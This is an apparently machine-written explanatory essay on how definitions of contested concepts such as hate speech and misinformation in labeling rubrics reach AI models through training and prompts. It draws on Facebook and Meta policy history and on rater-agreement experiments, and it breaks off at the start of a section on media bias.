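# How definitions of contested concepts in labeling rubrics shape AI model behavior

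## What a labeling rubric is and how its definitions can reach a model

Data labeling means attaching judgments to examples so that a machine-learning model can learn from them or developers can check what a model does. A rater might read a social media post and mark it as hate speech, or compare two answers from a chatbot and pick the less biased one. Raters usually work from a rubric, a document of definitions, rules and examples that social scientists call a codebook and companies tend to call guidelines.

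Some words in a rubric are easy to define. Others, such as "hate speech" and "misinformation", mean different things to different fluent speakers. Whoever writes the rubric must choose one meaning or leave the choice to the raters, and a model trained on the labels may learn the chosen meaning. How often this happens and how large the effect is are empirical questions.

### Contested concepts and operational definitions

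The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the classic account of such disputes in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), where he compared two disagreements about a painting. Testing the paint could settle whether a picture is in oils or tempera, because both sides agree on what "oils" means. But people who disagree about whether the picture is a work of art may not agree on how to use that term. Gallie held that some disputes of this second kind are genuine even though argument never resolves them, with respectable arguments and evidence on both sides.

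Gallie set seven conditions for a contested concept. It must express an appraisal. The thing it appraises must be complex, have parts that people can rank in different orders, and be open to change in ways that nobody can predict. Each party must also know that others contest its use of the word. The last two conditions are that all parties look back to a shared exemplar and that their competition plausibly helps to preserve or develop what was good in it. These two separate a real contest from a confusion in which people use one word for two things. Democracy is one of Gallie's cases. For some people it means mainly that a majority can choose and remove governments, for others that every citizen has an equal chance of attaining office, and for others that citizens take a continuous part in political life. A country can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so people who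 disagree about whether it is democratic can each have good reasons.

Hate speech fits Gallie's account only loosely, since he wrote about achievements and "hate speech" is a term of condemnation. The term does express an appraisal, though. *Hate Speech*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that it marks speech as a candidate for censure, so the choice of definition has serious implications. The entry treats the term as essentially contested, but it also reports the legal philosopher Alexander Brown's view that "hate speech" is ambiguous and covers a family of meanings. If Gallie's account applies, two rubrics that disagree offer rival definitions of one concept, but if Brown is right, they may be defining different things. Neither view provides a correct definition for a rubric writer to look up. A looser test than Gallie's is enough for studying rubrics, namely that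 people who all understand the word disagree about its proper definition.

An operational definition adds a way to decide individual cases. The idea goes back to the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations, such as the steps for measuring length. He concluded that there are, strictly speaking, two concepts of length, because people measure the distance to a goal post with a stick but the distance to a far star by a chain of inference. *Operationalism* (2009), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard this doctrine as extreme. A rubric author doesn't have to accept this doctrine to use an operational definition. They can believe that there is more to hate speech than any checklist and still need a checklist, because a rater has to put some label on each post.

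Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the path from concept to measurement into stages, using text that demeans social groups as their example. The broad concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". Researchers first narrow it, perhaps to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then tie it to patterns that a reader can spot, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. After that, they write guidelines, choose and train raters, and count. The sentence "Men are pigs" equates a group with an animal, but it would score zero here because the example list of groups doesn't include men. Researchers would have made that choice before writing any guidelines, so the counting procedure is not at fault.

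In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that debates among computer scientists about how to measure fairness are really debates about what fairness is, and so about values. They add that the mathematical form of these debates makes them less accessible to the people the systems affect most. A rubric line about which groups count seems open to the same worry, since it involves a choice about values but reads like an instruction about procedure.

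### The parts of a rubric

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) puts three political science codebooks into a common format. Each entry has the usual parts: a label, a short definition, clarifications that add inclusions or exclusions, and examples of texts that do and do not belong. One codebook sorts news reports about political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. It defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or an informal crowd that turns violent. It excludes clashes in which either side is a state force, so students fighting the police count as a violent political demonstration. As an exception, two or more clashes around a single event count as a riot even if the police take part.

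The examples in this codebook add to its one-sentence definitions. In one, a mob beats police officers who had raided a gambling den. The correct label is violent political demonstration, although that category requires a political event and a gambling raid is not obviously one. In another, rivals attack two brothers over a land dispute. The correct label is riot, although nothing in the report points to a crowd or sizeable groups. A rater who had learned only the definitions could easily get both cases wrong.

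Raters also need rules for items that fit two entries or none. Halterman and Keith have the model pick the single label that best matches the story. Many rubrics include a fallback category such as "other", but Tai and Li (2026) point out in *When F1 Is Not Enough* that models may use it too often or too rarely if the rubric does not say when it applies. The project also needs a rule for resolving disagreements between raters, such as a majority vote or a ruling by an expert.

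Two projects can define the same label differently. Halterman and Keith note that the Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue, while CAMEO, a widely used scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. A rally for a president would therefore count as a protest in the first project but not in the second.

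*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) says that anyone who reads a codebook, human or language model, should be able to label a text with minimal disagreement. Real rubrics can fall well short of this. Tai and Li cite a codebook that sorts statements about European Council summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or merely describes. After several rounds of training and refinement, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Independent coders who worked from the released text reached about 0.43. Training may not explain the whole gap, since the two groups were different people, but a likely reason is that the original coders worked out conventions in discussion and never wrote them into the codebook.

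Labeling rubrics are often not publicly available. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers set out to repeat the labeling behind a series of political science studies, but most of the codebooks were unpublished. They reconstructed the definitions from the articles, using GPT-5.5 as a drafting aid. Their template has a definition of at most ten words, followed by rules for when the answer is yes, when it is no, and which cases are tricky. Most of the detail is in those rules, because they determine which cases an abstract concept covers.

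Better drafting solves some of these problems. Tai and Li distinguish unclear wording, which an editor can fix, from disagreements that require a new substantive criterion. Deciding whether an insult to men is hate speech will often require such a criterion, and somebody has to choose it.

### Whose judgment the labels record

A project also has to decide whether raters should apply the rubric's definition or their own. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach prescriptive annotation and the second descriptive annotation. For the descriptive approach, they gave raters the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and asked them to disregard what other people might think. For the prescriptive approach, the question was "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a link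 to detailed criteria and a request to disregard one's own feelings.

Under a prescriptive rubric, disagreement between raters is a sign that somebody misapplied the rules or that the rules have a gap. Under descriptive annotation, disagreement may be what the project set out to record, and a majority vote would discard it. A company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive ones. The researcher also needs enough raters from the right population, because the choice of raters determines whose definitions the labels reflect. Röttger and colleagues complain that most earlier datasets had aimed at neither, so their labels captured no clear range of opinion and followed no consistent rule.

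The line is not perfectly sharp, because every rubric has gaps and raters fill them with their own judgment even when told not to. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) add in *Hate Speech Criteria* that a project that wants raters' opinions should still say on which points it wants them. For instance, it might define what counts as an attack but let raters decide which groups can be victims.

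### One sentence under several definitions

Whether "Men are pigs" counts as hate speech can depend on one clause in a rubric's definition. Khurana and colleagues describe a dominant group as one that enjoys privilege, carries no stigma and is generally favored by society's institutions. They say a rubric can leave such groups out, treat them like any other group, or cover them under stricter conditions, for example only when somebody calls for violence. Separately, the rubric's author can require incitement or accept any insult to a group. The table applies four possible definitions to the sentence, assuming the author regards men as a dominant group where the model will be used.

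| Definition in the rubric | "Men are pigs" | "Women are pigs" | A call to attack men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults and attacks, non-dominant groups only | Not hateful | Hateful | Not hateful |
| Incitement to violence or hatred, any group | Not hateful | Not hateful | Hateful |
| Any insult or attack, any group | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| Any insult or attack, but only calls for violence where the group is dominant | Not hateful | Hateful | Hateful |

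Three of the four definitions give "Men are pigs" the same label, but for different reasons. A test containing only this sentence could not distinguish those three definitions, but the examples in the other two columns can.

One argument for leaving dominant groups out is that hateful words can do far more damage to people who lack power, though Khurana and colleagues note that some laws, such as Dutch law, do not make this distinction. The argument for covering every group is partly practical. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, reject a fixed list of groups because such lists are often specific to one culture and new targets can emerge. The definition they adopt covers language that "attacks or diminishes" a group as well as language that incites violence or hate, so it would most likely cover "Men are pigs".

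Raters have to interpret even a fairly clear clause. Someone could argue that calling men pigs stirs up hatred of men, and the incitement definition would then need a further rule about what counts as incitement. Röttger and colleagues gave one group of raters a short definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, with women as the example. Under that definition, each rater has to decide whether men are a protected group too. Many laws protect people on grounds of sex, which would suggest that they are.

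### Three routes from a rubric to a model's behavior

The oldest way for a rubric's definitions to reach a model is through the training of a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories such as hateful and not hateful. Raters use the rubric to label thousands of examples, and the classifier learns to reproduce their labels without being given the rubric. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that such a classifier has to infer the policy from what items with the same label have in common. If the rubric excludes insults to men but the training data contain few such insults, the classifier may never learn the exclusion. If the rubric later changes, the classifier stays the same until someone retrains it.

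Chatbots mostly learn from comparisons. A rater, or a language model acting as a judge, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one according to a rubric. Preference training then moves the chatbot towards the kind of answer that won, so the rubric's definitions affect the chatbot indirectly, through the choice of winner. Suppose a user asks for a joke about men, and the chatbot produces one answer with a mild insult and another with a polite refusal. A rubric that counts any insult to a group as hateful favors the refusal, while one that counts only insults to non-dominant groups may favor the joke. After many such comparisons, the difference would show up in what the chatbot writes and declines to write.

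On the third route, developers put the rubric in a language model's prompt at the time of use instead of training the model on the definition. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, for this purpose. Developers can supply any policy, including their own, and change it without retraining the model. In 2026, OpenAI published teen safety policies as prompts for the model, after outside groups such as Common Sense Media had advised on what content to cover and how to treat edge cases.

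A model may not apply a definition even when the text is in its prompt. Halterman and Keith warn that a language model may fall back on the idea of a "protest" that it absorbed from its original training data and pay little attention to the definition it was given. High accuracy does not rule this out. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that when a category's name, definition and examples all support the same answer, a correct label cannot show which of them the model used. The study therefore reassigns the definitions so that a category's name and its definition support different answers.

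### How large a shift to expect

Suppose a project replaces its definition of hate speech with a broader one, has raters label the same posts again, and retrains its classifier. Let s be the share of items on which the two definitions disagree, c the share of those labels that raters actually change, and g the share of that change that the model learns. The shift in the model's positive rate, meaning the share of items that it marks as hateful, is then about

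s × c × g

In an example with invented numbers, the two definitions disagree on 400 of 10,000 posts, or 4%. Raters change the label on 300 of those, so c is 0.75. The model picks up 80% of those changes, or 240 posts. The positive rate rises by 4% × 0.75 × 0.8 = 2.4 percentage points, so a classifier that used to flag 10% of posts would now flag 12.4%.

If any of the three factors is close to zero, the effect is too. A new rule about insults to men has no effect on a forum where nobody insults men, because s is zero there, but it can have a large effect in a sample chosen for its borderline cases. Raters who skim the rubric or disagree with it keep c low. The model's share, g, is likely to be lower when the affected posts are rare or look much like posts whose labels stayed the same. On the preference route, s becomes the share of comparisons in which the two definitions favor different answers.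 When a model reads the rubric at the moment of use, there are no raters and no retraining, so c and g are replaced by a single number, the share of disputed items on which the model follows the new text.

The formula assumes that all the changes run in one direction. Suppose instead that the new definition makes 3% of posts newly hateful and 1% newly acceptable. With the same c and g, the positive rate rises by only 1.2 points, although the model labels 2.4% of posts differently. If the two percentages were equal, the positive rate would stay the same, and a study that reported only that rate would show no change.

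The formula also assumes that g is a fraction, which may not hold, since a model might extend the new rule to posts on which both definitions agree. Later training may also amplify a shift, for instance if developers use the classifier to filter another model's training data, or if preference training keeps rewarding a small tilt. The formula can't predict how much amplification occurs in practice, so that has to be measured.

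Propagation is the change in a model's output that a change in the definition causes, with all else held fixed. Two classifiers built on different existing datasets usually differ in their definitions, but also in the posts, the raters, the year of collection and the way the project resolved disagreements, and any of these could cause a gap between them. Comparing two companies' chatbots has the same problem. Tai and Li show how to isolate the definition's effect on the third route. They change the codebook while keeping the model, the prompt and all other settings the same, and they evaluate each version on documents that played no part in the revision.

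An experiment with trained classifiers needs more controls. Researchers should assign raters to the definitions at random, give them the same posts, and train the same kind of model in the same way on each set of labels. They should repeat the training several times, since two runs on identical labels can differ a little. The definitions should be of similar length and come with similar examples, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of more instruction. The researchers should then run both models on the same new posts and compare the outputs directly. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because each model could match 90% of the labels made under its own definition while the two classified every insult to men differently.

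## Policy documents that record how platforms defined hate speech and misinformation

Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube write rubrics that thousands of paid reviewers apply to posts, and they build classifiers to enforce the same rules on far more posts than reviewers could handle. Companies publish some of these rubrics and journalists have obtained others, so researchers can often find out how a platform defined hate speech in a given month. The effects of a new definition are much harder to determine, because companies tend to change their software at around the same time.

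### From gut feeling to a rulebook

In 2008, Facebook's rules for reviewers fitted on one page. Angwin and Grassegger (2017) report in *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, a ProPublica investigation, that the page listed things to delete, such as nudity and images of Hitler, and ended with an instruction to take down anything else that made reviewers uncomfortable. YouTube's first reviewers also worked from one page of bullet points in 2006, which grew into a six-page booklet within months.

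Dave Willner, who joined Facebook's content team in 2008, later explained that if you tell forty college students to delete all racist speech, they won't agree on what is racist. Such disagreement mattered less while most reviewers were young Americans in Palo Alto who resembled the site's users. From 2009, Facebook outsourced some of the work through an office in Dublin and later added a team in Hyderabad, while the number of users and posts kept growing. Willner replaced value judgments with features that any reviewer could observe, and the rulebook reached 15,000 words.

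Under the rule for threats, for example, reviewers checked whether a post specified a time, place, method and target, and removed it if it specified any three. Two reviewers on different continents can apply that test and get the same answer. But a threat that names a person and a weapon, with no time or place, meets only two conditions and stays up, however frightening it is.

The public wording also became more specific. The Future of Free Speech's *Scope Creep* (2023) traces Facebook's rules from the 2004 terms of use, which did not mention hate speech, to a 2005 ban on "hateful, or racially, ethnically or otherwise objectionable" content. In 2011, Facebook prohibited "singling out" people on the basis of nine characteristics, and a year later it replaced this with a ban on "attacks", which is arguably narrower. The public text did not define an attack or sort attacks into three tiers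 until 2018. More detail usually meant broader coverage.

A platform may enforce a rule for years before publishing it. In June 2021, Facebook added to its public policy that hate speech means attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions", and The Future of Free Speech treats this as a new limit. But Facebook's reviewers were already allowing "I hate Islam" and deleting "I hate Muslims" in 2012, and the policy team relied on that distinction when it left up the anti-Islamic film *Innocence of Muslims*. Any fall in removals caused by this limit would therefore probably have begun by 2012, rather than after June 2021.

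### Why Facebook protected "white men" but not "black children"

One of the training slides that Angwin and Grassegger obtained showed three groups: female drivers, black children and white men. Reviewers had to pick the one that Facebook protected from hate speech, and the correct answer was white men.

A Facebook reviewer first splits the description of a group into its traits, then checks each trait against a list of protected categories: race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. If every trait is on the list, Facebook deletes slurs, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack on the group. Otherwise, the group is only a "subset" of a protected category, and users have much more freedom to attack it.

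| Group | Traits | Protected in 2017? |
|---|---|---|
| White people | Race | Yes |
| White men | Race, sex | Yes |
| Black children | Race, age (not on the list) | No |
| Female drivers | Sex, driving (not on the list) | No |
| Radicalized Muslims | Religion, radical views (not on the list) | No |

Two posts from 2017 illustrate the rule. Clay Higgins, a US congressman, wrote "Kill them all" about "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left the post up because being radicalized is not a protected trait. The poet Didi Delgado wrote that all white people are racist, with no such qualifier, and Facebook deleted the post and disabled Delgado's account for a week.

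Oddly, adding the word "children" removed the protection, even though every black child is also a black person. Facebook could have protected any group with at least one protected trait, which would have covered all five rows of the table. According to a person familiar with the decision, it didn't because some subgroups, such as female drivers, didn't seem especially sensitive and the default was to allow speech.

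The approach suited consistent enforcement because reviewers needed only the list and did not have to decide which groups were dominant in which country, a question that Khurana and colleagues later put to rubric writers. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, conceded that the policies "do not always lead to perfect outcomes" but said this was the reality of having global rules for people with very different ideas about what is acceptable. The law professor Danielle Citron objected that such color-blind rules protect the people who need it least and deny protection to those who need it most.

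Citron objects mainly to treating all races and sexes alike, which is why white men were protected. Black children were unprotected because of how the rules treated subsets, which Facebook could change while still treating all races and sexes alike. It soon made part of that change. ProPublica's follow-up later in 2017, *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, says that Facebook had added age to the list in response to the first article, although poor children and Indian taxi drivers remained unprotected subsets. The change log for the *Hateful conduct* policy of Meta, Facebook's owner, begins in 2018. Its earliest wording also protects subsets from the most severe attacks, unless they are described as having committed violent or sexual crimes. In March 2020, the public text began to protect age when an attack pairs it with another protected characteristic.

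The slide shows the answer Facebook wanted from reviewers, but not how they ruled on real posts. Facebook told Angwin and Grassegger that it audited every reviewer's work weekly. ProPublica then asked the company about 49 decisions that readers had complained about. Facebook admitted mistakes in 22 cases and defended 19. Reviewers had never ruled on six of the others, and Facebook said it lacked the information to judge the last two. In one pair of posts, reviewers removed "Death to the Muslims" but left up an image saying that the only good Muslim is a dead one, although both broke the rule. Because readers had disputed these decisions, 22 out of 49 is a poor estimate of the overall error rate, but the mistakes show that reviewers' labels could contradict the written definition even on posts that seem easy.

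### New priorities for the detection software

Treating all groups alike continued to cause problems. At a policy forum in January 2019, Facebook (2019) staff considered whether to treat gender differently from other protected characteristics. The company's research had found that people considered "boys are gross" less severe than "the trans community is gross", but both broke the rule. At another forum that April, Facebook (2019) staff discussed posts like "I don't like men; I like women", which state a sexual preference. They agreed that the rule might catch too many of these posts, but loosening it would also loosen it for every other protected characteristic.

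The April slides also describe how the company prepares a policy change. Staff label real posts to see which would stay up and which would come down if the policy changed. This amounts to estimating s, the share of items on which two definitions disagree, which can't be determined from their wording alone.

The Future of Free Speech lists several additions that Facebook made to its written policy in 2020, including a ban on Holocaust denial. A separate change that year affected only Facebook's moderation software. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) describes this change, drawing on internal documents about a project called WoW, for "worst of the worst". Since mid-2019, Facebook's algorithms had been deleting some hate speech without a human reviewer. The project scored types of attack by their perceived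 harm, so that "Gay people are disgusting" took priority over "Men are pigs". In October 2020, engineers told a small group of colleagues that the software would no longer automatically delete contemptuous comments about "Whites", "men" and "Americans".

Facebook's written rule still classed comments such as "Men are pigs" as hate speech, and users could still report them. But the software treated them differently, and according to the documents, automated deletions fell by roughly 10,000 posts a day. Inferring a model's behavior from a policy page is therefore risky, because the software that enforces a rule can change while the rule stays the same.

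In 2021, The Washington Post reported how the project came about. Facebook showed 75 examples of hate speech to more than 10,000 users. Of the ten they rated worst, nearly all attacked minority groups, and five were about Black people. The researchers proposed that the software automatically delete only hate speech against five groups (Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race) and direct threats against anyone. Senior executives rejected most of the proposal in early 2020. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said the full plan would have reduced automated removals of, for example, statements that women are inferior.

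The Post also cites an April 2020 document according to which about 90% of hate speech takedowns concerned contempt, inferiority or disgust aimed at white people and men. The Post says the time frame is unclear. AdExchanger's *The Amount Of Hate Speech Facebook Found On Its Platform Doubled* gives 22.5 million removals for the second quarter of 2020, or about 247,000 a day. A drop of 10,000 a day would be only 4% of that. If 90% of all removals had been of this kind, ending the automatic ones should have reduced removals by far more, so the 90% probably describes a narrower set of removals or another period.

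The quarterly removal totals are also a poor measure of definitions. Removals had already more than doubled from 9.6 million in the first quarter of 2020 when Facebook added "harmful stereotypes" to its definition that August, and the company attributed the rise to better detection.

Civil rights advocates welcomed the new priorities as overdue. The Future of Free Speech objected that a group can be a minority in one country and a majority in another. Muslims, for example, are the majority in more than 40 countries, and the reported change did not seem to allow for that. Facebook had avoided this difficulty in its 2017 rule by ignoring who holds power.

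### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta replaced its "hate speech" policy with one on "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025) recorded the change in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks the terms of online services. Meta deleted the statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and a warning that it may promote offline violence. Meta kept the same list of protected characteristics but changed what counts as an attack.

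The table compares Meta's policy wording just before the rewrite with the new text. The example sentences are invented, and the verdicts come from reading each version literally.

| Sentence | Before January 2025 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Men are pigs" | Banned as a comparison to animals | Banned as a comparison to animals |
| "Women are property" | Banned by a specific example | The example is gone |
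| "Immigrants are filth" | Banned | Apparently allowed |
| "I hate Muslims" | Banned as an expression of hate | Unclear |
| "Gay people are mentally ill" | Banned as an insult about mental health | Expressly allowed |
| "Women should not be soldiers" | Probably banned as economic exclusion | Expressly allowed |

Meta protects immigrants only from the most severe tier of attacks. That tier used to include comparisons to filth, but Meta removed them and now lists "dirtiness" among the insults in the second tier, which does not cover immigrants. In 2017, reviewers could let users call migrants "filthy" but not "filth", and the new text seems to allow both. Meta also deleted the examples "I hate" and "I despise", but the policy's introduction still bans "expressions of contempt or disgust", so reviewers would need further guidance to decide whether to allow "I hate Muslims".

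The Independent points out that Meta's published policy is only a summary of more detailed rules that the company usually keeps secret, so a deleted line doesn't prove that reviewers stopped enforcing it. Sometimes a deleted line is still elsewhere in the policy, as with a ban on comparing Black people to farm equipment, which moved from one list to another.

Meta presented the rewrite as a matter of free expression. Ortutay (2025) reports in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited "recent elections" as a catalyst. The company argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress, especially about immigration and gender. FIRE, an American free speech group, said the changes closely matched its own proposals. The LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD replied in *Meta and Mark Zuckerberg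 Remove Long-Standing Anti-LGBTQ Hate Speech Policies* that the company had abandoned industry-standard rules and made its platforms unsafe for users and advertisers.

The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions, recommended in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* that Meta drop the word "transgenderism" from its policy. Meta promised to consider updating its terminology, but on October 25, 2026, the policy still contained both the word and the January 2025 permissions.

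Removals fell after the rewrite. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) lists other changes from the same months. The company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, required more confidence before a removal, and relied more on users' reports for less severe violations. Any of these would have reduced removals under the old wording too, so the new definition can't be credited with the whole drop. Social Media Today also noted a 7% reduction in proactive detection of hateful conduct, which either the new definition or the other changes could explain.

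Meta's evidence that little harm followed has a related weakness. The company reported that the prevalence of violating content, an estimate of how often users see it, stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. But "violating" presumably means violating the current rules. If the new definition covers three quarters of what the old one did, a steady figure would mean that posts breaking the old rule had become a third more common. Meta's claim to have reduced enforcement mistakes in the United States has the same weakness, because whether a removal is a mistake depends on the rule in force. The company first said these mistakes had halved, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later reported a cut of more than 75%.

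Meta has acknowledged that its prevalence figures depend on labeling. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently because Meta had improved its reviewers' training and workflows, which changed how they labeled the samples. New instructions to raters can therefore change a published figure, though this example concerns nudity rather than hate speech, and Meta doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the workflows. By mid-2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the precision of enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong by the company's own standards.

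The wording may now affect Meta's software more directly. In 2025, the company said it had begun testing large language models trained on its Community Standards to judge whether posts break the rules. (Its chatbots have separate rules.) The public documents don't show how such a model handled the rewrite. An outsider could give the old and new texts to another model that labels posts using a written policy, then compare its labels for the same posts, but this would test that model and not Meta's.

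### Misinformation rules that defer to health authorities

Anyone writing a rule on misinformation has to specify who decides what is false. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook mostly left this to health authorities and outside fact-checkers. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (Rosen, 2020), the company's running account of its policy, describes how this worked. Facebook removed false claims that could lead to imminent physical harm, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the virus. It sent other claims to independent fact-checkers, then labeled the ones they rated false and showed them to fewer people.

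To decide whether to remove a post about a virus, a reviewer only had to check whether its claim matched an entry on a list that Facebook had drawn up with expert advice. This was easier than judging whether the claim was true, but it means the label for the same post can change when the experts' position changes.

On February 8, 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook added "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured" to the claims it would remove. On May 26, after consulting public health experts, it announced that it would no longer remove the claim "in light of ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19". A reviewer following the rules would therefore have deleted a post making the claim in April but left up an identical post in June.

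Facebook had stopped treating the matter as settled, but its announcement did not say or imply that the claim was true. Taking the claim off the removal list did not amount to approval either, since under the February rules fact-checkers could still rate claims that were not on the list.

The scope of Facebook's February ban is not entirely clear. The Associated Press (2021) described it as covering the claim that the virus "was created in a Chinese lab". Facebook's wording was "man-made or manufactured", which, read literally, does not cover a natural virus that escaped from a laboratory by accident. The announcement does not show whether reviewers and software followed that distinction.

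Facebook reversed the ban just after President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origin (Fortune, 2021), and public discussion of the question was growing. Any increase in posts about a laboratory origin after May 26 could reflect the news, the new rule or both. In its announcement, Facebook did not say how many posts it had removed under the ban.

The company did publish broader figures for the previous year, which suggest how many posts a single judgment could affect. Facebook's software looked for duplicates of each debunked claim, so in March 2020 about 4,000 fact-checking articles led to warnings on about 40 million posts, an average of 10,000 posts per article. In April, 7,500 articles led to warnings on 50 million posts, an average of about 6,700. If a fact-checker's definition of "false" was too broad or too narrow, the software could repeat the error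 thousands of times, though the totals don't show how often it did.

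## Experiments that change what human raters are told

Researchers can rarely use the history of platform policies to separate the effect of new wording from that of new software. Experiments can isolate the effect of wording by randomly assigning raters different instructions for the same posts. Most of these experiments examine only the labels and do not train a classifier on them. Their results are still relevant because a classifier can learn a definition from labels only if the raters applied it.

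### Showing raters a short definition

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on German tweets about the European refugee crisis. They first labeled several hundred tweets themselves, with two of six researchers reading each one. The researchers all knew the academic definitions of hate speech, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was only 0.38.

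They then recruited 56 internet users and gave them all the same 20 tweets. Twenty-five of them, chosen at random, saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and above every tweet, while the other 31 saw no definition. Participants answered three questions about each tweet.

| Question | With definition | Without definition |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hate speech? (yes) | 32.6% | 40.3% |
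| Should Twitter ban it? (yes) | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| How offensive is it? (mean, 1 to 6) | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Only the difference in answers about banning was statistically significant. People without a definition would have left up more than half of the tweets they called hate speech. People with the definition gave the same answer to both yes-or-no questions in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues concluded that these participants had partly aligned their own opinion with the definition.

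The participants may instead have understood the question differently, without changing their minds about what people should be free to post. Twitter had worded its definition as a prohibition, beginning with "You may not promote violence", so someone who thought a tweet met the definition could easily infer that Twitter should ban it. The definition also seemed to lower the share of positive answers on the hate speech labels by about eight percentage points, but a sample of 56 people is too small to distinguish a drop of that size from chance.

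The definition did not make raters consistently more reliable. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across both groups and all three questions, far below the 0.80 Krippendorff recommends and the 0.66 he accepts for less demanding uses. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, later attributed this low reliability to aligning with the definition, but that can't be right, because people who never saw the definition disagreed about as much.

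The two groups did rank the tweets similarly. When many people in one group called a tweet hate speech, many in the other group usually did too, with a correlation of 0.895. This would make sense if most people roughly agreed on which tweets were worse but disagreed on how bad a tweet had to be to count as hate speech, which Twitter's definition didn't specify.

### What detailed guidelines add

Röttger and colleagues tested much longer instructions in their work on descriptive and prescriptive annotation. They recruited 60 raters in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned 20 to each of three groups. Every rater labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

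The first group of raters gave their personal opinion, the second applied detailed guidelines, and the third saw only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 67% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 71% | 0.78 |

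Fleiss' kappa is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance figures in the table are calculated from the published agreement and kappa. They are high because most labels in each group fell into the same category, so raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would still often match. An agreement of 73.9% is therefore only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while raters given detailed guidelines got more than three quarters of the way.

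Comparing only the first two groups would not have shown why agreement rose, because the second group received a different question as well as the guidelines. Asking about "criteria" instead of personal feelings might have been enough. The third group makes that unlikely, since it had the question about criteria and a one-sentence definition but agreed no more than the people who gave their own opinions. These two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that raters given a one-sentence definition mostly fall back on their own views.

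The second group's prompt asked raters to disregard their own feelings, a request missing from the third group's prompt. This difference could account for some of the gap between 0.15 and 0.78, although it seems unlikely to account for most of it. The experiment also can't separate the effects of different parts of the guidelines, such as the definitions, the examples and the rules for difficult cases.

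Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose tweets on which three earlier raters, working on the source dataset, had split two to one. Agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample, even with a short definition, because many posts are obviously hateful or harmless. But raters most need a definition for borderline posts, and on those, a one-sentence definition hardly helped.

### Why agreement does not make a definition right

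A kappa of 0.78 means that raters are mostly interchangeable, but it is no evidence that their shared definition is a good one. A rubric that called a post hateful whenever it contained the word "pigs" would produce almost perfect agreement, but it would also flag a farmer's advertisement for pigs. Similarly, any two reviewers who correctly applied Facebook's 2017 rule would agree that it protected white men but not black children, but their agreement would not answer the objection that the rule was unjust.

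Röttger and colleagues tested only one set of detailed guidelines. If they had told one group of raters that insults to men count as hate speech and another group that they don't, raters within each group might still have reached an agreement score of 0.78, even though the two groups gave "Men are pigs" opposite labels.

### Different questions and definitions for media bias

Research on media bias comes closer to comparing rival definitions. For *Do You Think It's Biased?*, Spinde, Kreuter and colleagues (2021) collected 824 questions from earlier studies and condensed them to 48. In their survey, 663 Americans each read one of 190 news articles and answered all 48 on scales from −10 to 10.

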